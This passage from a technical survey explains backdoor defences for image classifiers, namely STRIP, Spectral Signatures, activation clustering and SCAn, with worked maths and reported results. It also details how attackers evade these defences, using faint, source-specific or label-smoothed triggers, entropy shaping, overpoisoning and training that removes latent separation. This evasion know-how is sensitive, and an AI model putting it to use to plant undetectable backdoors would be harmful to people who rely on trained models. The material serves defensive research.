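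$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

and the score of the input is the average over the blends:

$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one class gets all the probability and $\log_2 M$ bits when all $M$ classes get equal probability, or 3.32 bits for ten classes. STRIP rejects the input if $H$ is at or below a threshold.

Take a model with ten classes and a triggered image whose blends all get a probability of 0.99 for the target class, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine. The entropy is

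$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 \tfrac{0.01}{9} = 0.014 + 0.098 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

Now take a clean image whose blends get 0.40 for one class, with the other 0.60 spread evenly:

$$-0.40 \log_2 0.40 - 0.60 \log_2 \tfrac{0.60}{9} = 0.529 + 2.344 \approx 2.87 \text{ bits}$$

Any threshold between 0.11 and 2.87 separates the two.

Real models are more confident about blends of clean images than the model in the example, so the entropy gap between clean and triggered inputs is narrower. Clean images averaged about 1 bit of entropy in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, roughly what a 60–40 split between two classes would give, and only 0.2 bits in their digit models. These figures are much lower than they would be if the output for such a blend were close to uniform over the classes, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*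 (2021) describes it.

The formula also departs slightly from the idea behind STRIP. It averages the entropies of separate predictions, so it measures how confident the model is about each blend rather than whether the predictions agree. A clean input can therefore cause a false alarm if the model confidently predicts different classes for different blends. For example, if the model calls one blend a truck and another a frog, each with probability 0.99, the average entropy is still 0.11 bits and the input looks triggered. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) instead describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction, which would be 1.09 bits here and would let the input through.

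### Setting the threshold without seeing a trigger

The defender has no triggered examples, so the threshold has to come from clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues compute the score for many clean images, fit a bell curve to the results, and choose a false-rejection rate, the share of clean inputs they are willing to turn away. For a rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. One of their CIFAR-10 models had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives

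$$0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$$

The listed value is 0.28, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The false-acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that score above the threshold.

Since the threshold depends on the model, STRIP has no universal cut-off like Neural Cleanse's index of 2. The bell curve used to set the threshold is unreliable near zero. For the digit model with a square trigger, a false-rejection rate of 0.05% puts the threshold below zero. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would accept every input at that setting.

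Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per model, with 100 blends for each image. They acted as a training-control attacker and gave the poisoned samples wrong labels. The results at a false-rejection rate of 1% were:

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean entropy (bits) | Threshold | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
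| Digits | Heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The STRIP paper reports a false-acceptance rate below 1%. That holds for the average, 0.46%, but not for the square trigger on digits. Raising the false-rejection rate to 3%, or 30,000 of every million clean images, lowers the square's rate to 0.75%. Most of the triggered images that STRIP wrongly accepted were harmless because the trigger had lost its effect on the model.

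The check is fast. On traffic signs, 10 blends per image were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that ordinarily takes 4.6. A defender can choose the number of blends, $N$, by raising it until the spread of the clean scores stops changing.

STRIP also works against some attacks that trouble Neural Cleanse, because it scores inputs rather than comparing classes or measuring a trigger's size. It made no errors when the trigger was a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image. When the attacker infected all ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with its own trigger, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any class at a false-rejection rate of 0.5%.

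All these backdoors share three properties that STRIP relies on. The trigger survives blending, it outweighs the rest of the image, and the model is extremely confident when the trigger is present. Ordinary training produces such backdoors even when the attacker doesn't aim for them. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign dataset using mislabelled images from just one class. The trigger still redirected 55% of images from all classes. When they stamped it on random pictures that belonged to no class, the model gave the target class 98.7% of the time. The model had evidently learned the trigger as a cue separate from the rest of the picture. To get past STRIP, an attacker has to prevent the model from learning such a cue, or make the cue fragile or weak.

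### Triggers that blending destroys

Overlaying a second image on the input weakens the trigger. If the two images are weighted equally, an opaque patch drops to half strength, and a patch already at one-fifth strength drops to one-tenth, where the other image's pixels may obscure it.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with triggers between 50% and 90% transparent. At a false-rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images at up to 80% transparency and 0.10% of them at 90%, where the trigger is almost invisible. The attack itself still succeeded 99.93% of the time.

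Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, got much worse results with faint triggers.

| Dataset | Trigger strength | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 15% | 63.4% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| Traffic signs | 20% | 74.0% | 11.2% |

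On clothing images, STRIP missed more than a third of the triggered inputs even though it rejected about a third of the clean ones. Xue and colleagues argue that the faint trigger no longer activates the backdoor once another image is blended over it, so the blends look like blends of clean images. The attack was an ordinary one that used wrong labels, and it wasn't designed to evade STRIP.

Xue and colleagues' results call for some caution, because the researchers were promoting a rival defence and used their own implementation of STRIP. But their results are closest to Gao and colleagues' on CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which Gao and colleagues tried transparent triggers, so part of the disagreement may come from the other datasets and triggers rather than from the implementation.

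*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) supports the view that STRIP's detection rate depends on the kind of trigger. With a false-rejection rate of 10%, STRIP caught 81.7% or 89.3% of images with a patch trigger, depending on how the attacker had planted the backdoor. It caught far fewer when the trigger was a blended picture, a physical object or a photo filter.

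An attacker can also make a trigger fragile on purpose. Gao and colleagues saw attack success dip slightly at 90% transparency and remarked that an attacker gives up some success to avoid STRIP. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses extra training to weaken the trigger, which lowers its success rate. The weakened trigger fails quickly as the perturbation grows, and the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlap substantially. The entropies stayed clearly apart when the success rate was left high. An attacker who can submit several images and needs only one to work may not mind the lower success rate.

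### Triggers that need the right image

When a trigger is source-specific, the model's prediction again depends on the content of the image. Gao and colleagues excluded such triggers from their threat model but tested one anyway, using a CIFAR-10 backdoor meant to work on seven of the ten classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks.

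Triggered and clean images still had visibly different entropy distributions, and inputs with extremely low entropy were more likely to carry the trigger. A defender with some triggered examples could use that difference, but STRIP assumes that the defender has none. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers.

Seven source classes out of ten is also a mild version of the problem, because most of the randomly drawn overlays then come from classes on which the trigger works. Tang and colleagues tested a harder version, with a data-only attacker and one source class among 43 traffic signs. Besides the mislabelled images, their attacker adds correctly labelled triggered images from other classes, so the model learns not to respond to the trigger alone. The attack succeeded on 98% of triggered images from the source class, while the trigger redirected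 less than 5% of the others. Two later data-only attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, also rely on correctly labelled triggered images.

STRIP's entropies for triggered and clean images overlapped more on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. If all classes are equally common, about ten of 100 random overlays come from the source class when there are ten classes, but only two or three do when there are 43. The other overlays add content that the backdoor has learned to ignore.

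They then gave STRIP the source class, which no real defender would know, and blended inputs only with images from that class. To catch 95% of triggered traffic signs, STRIP still had to reject 54.2% of clean ones. Mixing two pictures, even of the same kind of sign, blurs some of the features that the backdoor now needs. This is strong evidence because the attack is adaptive, the attacker never touches the training process, and the experiment rules out the most obvious explanation for the failure, that STRIP was blending inputs with images from other classes.

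A trigger can also depend on a feature that occurs in every class. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), including Gao, make the trigger work only when such a harmless feature is also present. For example, a face-recognition model might misidentify anyone who wears sunglasses and smiles, but correctly recognise the same person wearing sunglasses without smiling. This attack has no source class for a defender to identify. In their tests, they kept the trigger as simple as possible, using a fixed white square, so that the condition alone would explain the outcome. They tested eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse and Gao's own STRIP, and report that none was robust.

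Triggers made for a single image, such as those of the input-aware attack, are the extreme case of this, because a blend is no longer the image the trigger was made for. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports significantly higher entropy for its triggered images than for those of older attacks, on both everyday photographs and faces. Doan and colleagues found similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered images with Marksman, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) found substantial overlap on CIFAR-10 for a clean-label attack. These results compare distributions, so they indicate less exactly than detection rates how many triggered inputs would get through.

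*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) does give rates, but for malware detectors rather than image classifiers. Its score is the probability that a random triggered sample has lower entropy than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP scored 0.801 against a conventional backdoor and less than 0.486 against a selective one, which works only on some malware. Even with the conventional backdoor, STRIP missed 97% of triggered samples at a false-rejection rate of 3%, and a third of them at 15%.

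### Shaping the entropy

The attacks so far raise entropy by making the trigger fail on blends. An attacker who controls training can also raise it directly. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 model to give random answers when a triggered image had another image laid over it. Without an overlay, the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean accuracy was 86.6%, close to that of their other models. Clean and triggered inputs had similar entropies, so no threshold could separate them.

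The STRIP paper argues that the attack is still detectable because it changes the scores of clean inputs. These scores rose above 3.0 bits, almost the maximum for ten classes, compared with an average of 1.11 bits in the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. They also no longer followed a bell curve. A defender has to compute these scores anyway to set the threshold, and would see that something was wrong.

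This check works against the attack it was tested on, but a more careful attacker can evade it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that keeps the entropies of both clean and triggered inputs close to those of the original model without the backdoor. On handwritten digits, all the distributions were nearly identical, so the defender's check on clean entropies would find nothing. The attack success rate was 95.2% and clean accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 99.97% and 99.1% for the same attack without entropy matching.

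The disguise makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. The original model misclassified 0.8% of clean digits and the altered one 2.6%, so a defender who kept testing accuracy might notice. It is unclear whether accuracy would drop as much on harder datasets, since the paper tests the disguise only on digits. The attack uses poisoned samples with wrong labels, and it requires a great deal of access because it overwrites the weights of a model that is already running.

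### Backdoors with moderate confidence

A trigger succeeds when the target class gets the highest probability, even if that is only 51%. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022; later retitled *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*) uses this to plant a backdoor without the overconfidence that STRIP detects. The attacker can change only the training data. The attack is dirty-label, but it mislabels only some of the triggered images, so the model learns that the trigger makes the target class somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

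A little uncertainty in the model's prediction can be enough to raise a triggered image's entropy above STRIP's threshold. If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.60 and the image's true class 0.40, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Clean CIFAR-10 images had the same average entropy in Gao and colleagues' small-trigger experiment, where the threshold was 0.28. Blending would change the probabilities, but the entropy starts far above the threshold instead of just above zero.

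Peng and colleagues applied the method to a corner patch, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and WaNet's warp without its extra training step. They set STRIP's false-rejection rate to 1% and compared each ordinary attack with its smoothed version. The table gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed.

| Dataset | Patch, ordinary | Patch, smoothed | Wave, ordinary | Wave, smoothed | Warp, ordinary | Warp, smoothed |
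|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0.2% | 98.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0% | 98.8% | 19.5% | 99.95% | 27.8% | 100% |

Patch triggers give the clearest comparison. On digits, traffic signs and faces, STRIP caught almost all ordinary patches but almost no smoothed ones, even though both attacks used the same kind of trigger and poisoned the same number of images. Clean accuracy differed by at most about 0.6 percentage points between the two attacks.

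A single smoothed trigger is less reliable than an ordinary one because the model often assigns the target class a probability of only about 50%. Peng and colleagues therefore plant four triggers and combine them at attack time. Two were usually enough for an acceptable success rate, and all four raised it to between 94% and 100%. Each added trigger also generally makes the model more confident, which lowers the entropy of its predictions, so the attacker has to balance reliability against the risk of detection by STRIP.

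The CIFAR-10 row is weak evidence about smoothing, because STRIP also missed nearly all the ordinary attacks. Triggered images had lower entropy on average, but so many clean images also scored close to zero that the threshold for a 1% false-rejection rate was too low to catch almost any triggered images. Gao and colleagues had caught every triggered CIFAR-10 image at the same rate. The classifier may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues' network was about 94% accurate, compared with 87% for Gao and colleagues' networks, and it may have made confident predictions on blends of clean images, which STRIP treats as a sign of a trigger. However, Gao and colleagues found that detection improved when they moved from a network with two convolutional layers to a deeper one, so accuracy and depth can't be the whole explanation.

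Peng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same backdoors. The smoothed patch had an anomaly index of 3.93 on CIFAR-10, 3.83 on traffic signs and 2.16 on faces, all above the threshold of 2. A defender who used both defences would therefore still have caught it on three of the four datasets. The smoothed wave and warp triggers scored below 2 on all four, and STRIP missed at least 98.7% of the images carrying them. An attacker who changed only the training data got past both defences with either trigger.

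## How does Spectral Signatures find poisoned data, and what hides the poison?

Spectral Signatures examines the training set, which Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't need. The user trains a network on the suspect data, discards the images whose latent representations look most unusual, and trains a new network on the rest. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced the method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They assumed a data-only attacker, who knows the user's architecture and training algorithm and adds mislabelled images but doesn't train the model.

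Spectral Signatures depends on latent separation, which means that the latent representations of poisoned and clean images in the same class tend to form distinct groups. An attacker can hide the poison by removing this separation.

### Why poisoned images form a group of their own

A backdoored network classifies both a stamped truck and an ordinary bird as "bird", but for different reasons. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) offers two explanations for why this difference shows up in the latent representations. One is that the network learns a very strong signal for the trigger, because the signal has to outweigh the wheels and windscreen that would otherwise lead to "truck". Only the poisoned images carry this signal. The other is that recognising a stamp has little to do with recognising birds, so the network in effect learns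 two unrelated tasks, and ordinary training doesn't push it to represent their images alike.

Qi and colleagues plotted the representations of CIFAR-10 images under a range of data-only attacks. In the target class, the poisoned and clean images consistently formed two clusters.

The separation comes from training and is much weaker in the pixels themselves. When Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to the images, it could not detect the poison, even without the random flips and shifts usually used in training. Photographs of birds vary so much that a small stamp does not stand out.

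### Scoring the images

The user first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. The remaining steps handle one class at a time. For each of the $n$ images in a class, the user computes the latent representation $R(x_i)$ in a late layer and subtracts the class average:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i), \qquad M = \big[R(x_i) - \hat{R}\big]_{i=1}^{n}$$

$M$ is a matrix with one row per image. Its top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction in which the centred representations vary most. Each image gets an outlier score equal to its squared distance from the class average along that direction:

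$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The user removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network, from a random starting point, on what is left.

The user has to decide in advance how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and remove 1.5 times that number, which leaves room for some clean images with high scores. Since the user doesn't know the target class, they remove the same number from every class. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 500, the user discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of the training set.

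Setting the limit too low can leave enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor. If a class contains 500 poisoned images and the user allows for 250, the filter removes 375, so at least 125 stay even if the scores rank every poisoned image above every clean one. Turner and colleagues planted a patch backdoor with fewer than 125 poisoned images.

Researchers still use Spectral Signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a version of the score in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data.

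### How a small group stretches the data

Suppose a class has 95 clean images and 5 poisoned ones. Along one direction in the space of latent representations, the clean images are all at 0 and the poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image has a squared distance of 0.25 from it and each poisoned one 90.25. The poisoned images lie much farther from the average because there are fewer of them.

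The same gap helps the user find the right direction, because it adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 4.75$ to the variance along the line between the two groups and nothing at right angles to it. Unless the clean images vary even more in some other direction, the whole class varies most along this line, and $v$ points along it.

In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned representations, and $\Delta$ the difference between their averages. The covariance of the whole class is

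$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms describe the ordinary spread within each group, and the third adds variance only along $\Delta$.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 show this stretching. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes to the birds, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. With poisoned cars among the cats, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Simpler measures did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well. The lengths of their representation vectors overlapped substantially, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction was not enough either.

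### How far apart must the groups be?

A lemma in the paper gives a gap that is large enough for the method to work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average clean and poisoned representations, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition, for $\varepsilon$ below one half, is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If it holds, some cut-off distance from the class average, measured along $v$, separates the groups fairly well. Less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images lie beyond it, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images lie within it.

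The proof has three steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $\sigma^2/t^2$ of either group can lie more than $t$ from its own average in any given direction, so a line along which the averages are far apart separates most of the images. Next, a large gap forces $v$ to line up with it. Because $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the covariance formula gives

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; v^{\top}\Sigma_F v \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v, \Delta\rangle^2$$

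Under the lemma's condition, this makes $\langle v, \Delta\rangle^2$ at least two-thirds of $\|\Delta\|^2$, so most of the gap lies along $v$. The last step combines the other two to find the cut-off.

Taking square roots, the gap must be at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ times $\sigma$. The paper also has a version for a finite number of images, which replaces the 6 with a 10. This version holds with a probability of at least 90% if there are enough images and fewer than a quarter of them are poisoned.

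| Poisoned share of the class | Gap required, in standard deviations | Gap required, finite version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 3% | 14.1 | 18.3 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 31.6 |

The required gap grows as the poisoned share falls, because a smaller group adds less variance. An attacker who needs only a few poisoned images is therefore harder to catch this way, even without trying to evade the defence.

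The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. Their measurements suggest that real backdoors can violate it and still be easy to find. The poisoned planes moved the average representation of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, as in the paper's plots, this shift was one-eleventh of the gap between the clean and poisoned averages, which makes the gap about 68. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction ($1{,}194/\sqrt{5{,}000}$), so the gap was about 4 standard deviations, while the lemma requires 8.1. The same rough calculation gives 5.6 for the cars among the cats. The filter nevertheless removed nearly all the poison in attacks of this kind, so only a test can show whether a backdoor that violates the condition gets past it.

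### What the original tests found

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with eight pairs of source and target classes. Each trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape, and each attack added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the target class. The table shows some of their results, and its last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

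| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

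The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen attacks in the paper's main results. Retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the clean network's rate in all sixteen. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, so discarding many clean images did little harm.

The filter left the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. It missed 57 images when the trigger worked 74.2% of the time but none when it worked 99.8%. This fits the explanation that a strong trigger signal separates poisoned images from clean ones. The 57 remaining images were too few to restore the backdoor, which even 250 had only partly implanted.

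A class that contains different kinds of image might confuse the filter, since $v$ could point along the difference between two clean groups. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". When they added poisoned car images to this class, the filter removed all of them in all eight runs. When they instead labelled poisoned pet images as cars, at most 6 poisoned images remained.

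All these attacks were dirty-label, and none aimed to evade the filter. Two of the paper's four conference reviewers objected that it did not consider how an attacker might get around the defence (NeurIPS, 2018). The published version still does not test the defence against attacks designed to evade it.

### Activation clustering

A second defence from the same month looks for the same separation by sorting each class's images into two groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different group from the inventors of the blended-image attack, also start by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they reduce the last hidden layer's output for every image to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which splits mixed signals into separate sources. They then split the class into two groups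 with $k$-means clustering, which groups images so that each lies close to the centre of its group.

This clustering always returns two groups, even when all the images are clean. The user therefore needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tested three:

- **Size.** Poisoned classes split into a small poisoned group and a large clean one. Clean classes usually split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
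- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how much closer images lie to their own group than to the other. It was between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned classes and never above 0.11 for clean ones, so the two ranges overlap slightly.
- **Reclassification.** The user trains a new network without the suspect group and then asks it to classify that group. Clean images mostly get their own label back, while mislabelled ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. The test divides the number of images that get their own label by the number that go to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

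Reclassification was the most reliable of the three, but it depends on the poisoned images being mislabelled. A stamped image of a bird labelled "bird" would probably be classified as a bird, so the test would pass it even if the clustering had isolated it.

In their experiments, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, it put 99.97% of images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of American traffic signs. Merging several digits into one class, or drawing the poison from several source classes, made almost no difference. The attacks were again dirty-label and not adaptive.

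Chen and colleagues also found a faster repair than training from scratch. They gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images instead of 80 through the full training set, and it reduced the error rate from about a third to at most 1.6% for every class.

### Too much poison

Both defences assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class. An attacker can break this assumption by adding enough poisoned images, without changing the trigger or the training.

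In the earlier example, the 5 poisoned images at 10 were far from the average of 0.5. With 50 clean images at 0 and 50 poisoned ones at 10, the average is 5, and every image has a squared distance of 25 from it. The gap between the groups adds more variance than before, and $v$ still points in the right direction, but the scores no longer distinguish the groups.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) encountered this problem with an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well each defence ranked or flagged the poisoned images. A ranking score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

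| Poisoned share of the training set | Share of the target class | Spectral ranking score | Highest possible score | Poison flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% |

The highest possible score is below 1 because Tamang ranks images within each class before pooling the classes, so clean images from other classes reach the top ranks however well the method orders the target class. The maximum scores in that column follow from the class sizes, and they show that the drop from 0.934 to 0.811 comes mostly from the scoring. At 10%, however, the spectral method failed almost completely, although the attack worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

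Tamang does not explain why Spectral Signatures failed, but the failure is expected from the geometry. The poison made up exactly half of the target class, so both groups were equally far from the average. Clustering probably failed because the poisoned share was too large. To avoid false alarms, the software flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the class, and here it flagged no image in any class. Even with this cut-off, clustering flagged about 3% of the images in two of five runs on entirely clean data.

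The lemma is stated for any poisoned share below one half, but it can fail at 45%. Suppose the representations are single numbers, with the clean ones split equally between −1 and 1 and the poisoned ones between 2.7 and 4.7. The gap between the two groups' averages is 3.7, which exceeds the required 3.65. The class average is 1.665, so the clean images lie 0.665 or 2.665 from it and the poisoned ones 1.035 or 3.035. Any cut-off on this distance misplaces at least half of one group, but according to the lemma, some cut-off should misplace less than 45% of each. At small poisoned shares, the two groups lie at very different distances from the average and this problem doesn't arise.

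Adding this much poison is a crude way to hide it, because anyone who counted the labels would notice. In the CIFAR-10 test, it doubled the target class to 10,000 images, while the other classes shrank to fewer than 4,500 on average. The imbalance would be harder to notice in a dataset whose classes already differ greatly in size.

### Training the separation away

Tan and Shokri published a more general way to hide the poison in 2019. Their attacker controls training and adds a second network, which takes only the classifier's latent representations as input and learns to distinguish those of poisoned images from those of clean ones. The classifier's training objective penalises any difference that the second network can detect, so training makes the two kinds of representation more similar.

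This removes the gap between the averages that the lemma requires. If the averages were many standard deviations apart, the second network could easily learn a simple rule to separate the groups. A classifier that consistently prevents the second network from separating them must therefore keep the averages close. As $\Delta$ shrinks, the term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ disappears from the covariance, and $v$ points in the direction in which the images vary most for other reasons.

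The backdoor can work without a gap between the latent representations of poisoned and clean images. If the network gives a stamped truck a representation like a bird's, the last layer will classify it as a bird. Ordinary training puts the poisoned images in a separate group because that is an easy way to fit their labels, but the attacker's extra penalty rules out this separation.

Tan and Shokri report that the attack gets past the detection methods of the time, including the most advanced ones.

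A filter that can't tell poisoned images from clean ones still removes some of the poison by chance. If a third of a class is poisoned, removing 1.5 times that share discards half the class, and choosing those images at random would remove about half the poison. The remaining poison may still be enough to plant the backdoor again.

Like Spectral Signatures, activation clustering needs poisoned and clean images to form separate groups, but Tan and Shokri's training leaves no clear boundary between them. More sophisticated filters, such as SPECTRE and SCAn, also assume that the two groups separate in latent space.

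Tan and Shokri also tested pruning, the repair step in Neural Cleanse that switches off the neurons that react most to the trigger. It failed because training had made the latent representations of clean and poisoned inputs similar, so few neurons reacted to the trigger alone. Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender had recovered the trigger perfectly. Neural Cleanse's recovered triggers often differ from the real ones, so this assumption favours the defence and makes the failure of pruning more convincing. But the test doesn't show whether Neural Cleanse would have found the trigger.

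### Whose network computes the scores?

Tan and Shokri's attack is adaptive but not clean-label, because the poisoned samples carry wrong labels. It also falls outside the threat model for which Tran and colleagues designed Spectral Signatures, because the attacker trains the network that computes the scores and can shape its latent representations. In Tran and colleagues' procedure, the user trains that network.

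A user who holds the training data can ignore the supplied model, train a new network on the same data, and compute the scores with that network. The attacker's penalty wouldn't affect the new network. Tran and colleagues' results on ordinary backdoors suggest that the filter would then work well, provided the poisoned images are similar. The attack is most dangerous to someone who receives a model and its training data and uses the model to check the data. It also matters to a user who lacks the resources to train a network twice.

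Later attacks that shape the latent representations also require control of training. *DEFEAT*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, combines a faint trigger with a penalty on the difference between the features of a clean image and those of its triggered copy, measured by small extra classifiers attached to several layers of the network. Even with this penalty, the attack succeeded on at least 99.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with three different architectures, and clean accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of a clean model. The poisoned images are also mislabeled. Qi and colleagues list six attacks that aim to reduce latent separation, including Tan and Shokri's, and note that all assume control of the whole training process.

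An attacker who can change only the data faces a harder problem. In 2018, Chen and colleagues argued that this attacker would have to make poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class, without controlling the user's architecture or training settings. Standard methods for altering images could achieve this for the training images, but the network might memorise those images, and the trigger might then fail on new ones. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for this attacker to evade their defence, but said the question needed further work. Tan and Shokri's attack leaves that question open, because their attacker chooses the training settings.

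## Can an attacker who controls only the data hide the poison?

A data-only attacker can hide most of the poison from Spectral Signatures, and from stronger filters that also rely on latent separation. The most effective method in the published exchange keeps the correct labels on some triggered images and uses weaker, more varied triggers in training than during the attack. Qi and colleagues developed it after other researchers built two improved filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, that caught earlier data-only attacks.

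### A trigger that needs the right class

Tang and colleagues call the adaptive, dirty-label attack they used against STRIP a targeted contamination attack (TaCT). Its correctly labelled triggered images, which come from outside the source class, also help the attack evade filters that rely on latent separation. Because the network has to detect features of the source class as well as the trigger, those features also appear in the latent representation, which makes the poisoned images look less unusual.

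Activation clustering caught 95% of infected classes only by also flagging 77.5% of clean classes on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. It had flagged no clean classes when tested against ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse found the true target class in only 89 of 1,376 infected traffic-sign models.

Tang and colleagues say that Spectral Signatures fails too, but give no figures. Qi and colleagues later tested it on CIFAR-10, where it removed 62.9% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after retraining.

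### SCAn compares each class with the others

Tang and colleagues also built a detector for such attacks, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn). They treat the latent representation of an image in class $t$ as a sum,

$$r = \mu_t + u$$

where $\mu_t$ is common to the whole class and $u$ is variation such as lighting or pose. They assume that $u$ follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, a smile changes one person's face in much the same way as another's.

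The defender estimates the covariance of this variation, $S$, from a small set of trusted images. SCAn then asks whether one group or two describes each class better. It splits the class at random, computes the two averages, moves each image to the group with the nearer average, and repeats until the split settles. It measures distances relative to $S$, so a gap counts for more in a direction where images ordinarily vary little. The evidence for two groups is

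$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top} S^{-1} (r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\top} S^{-1} (r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the group that $r$ belongs to. Suppose the split is correct and each $\mu$ is a plain average. For $n$ images with a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the groups, the sum then simplifies to

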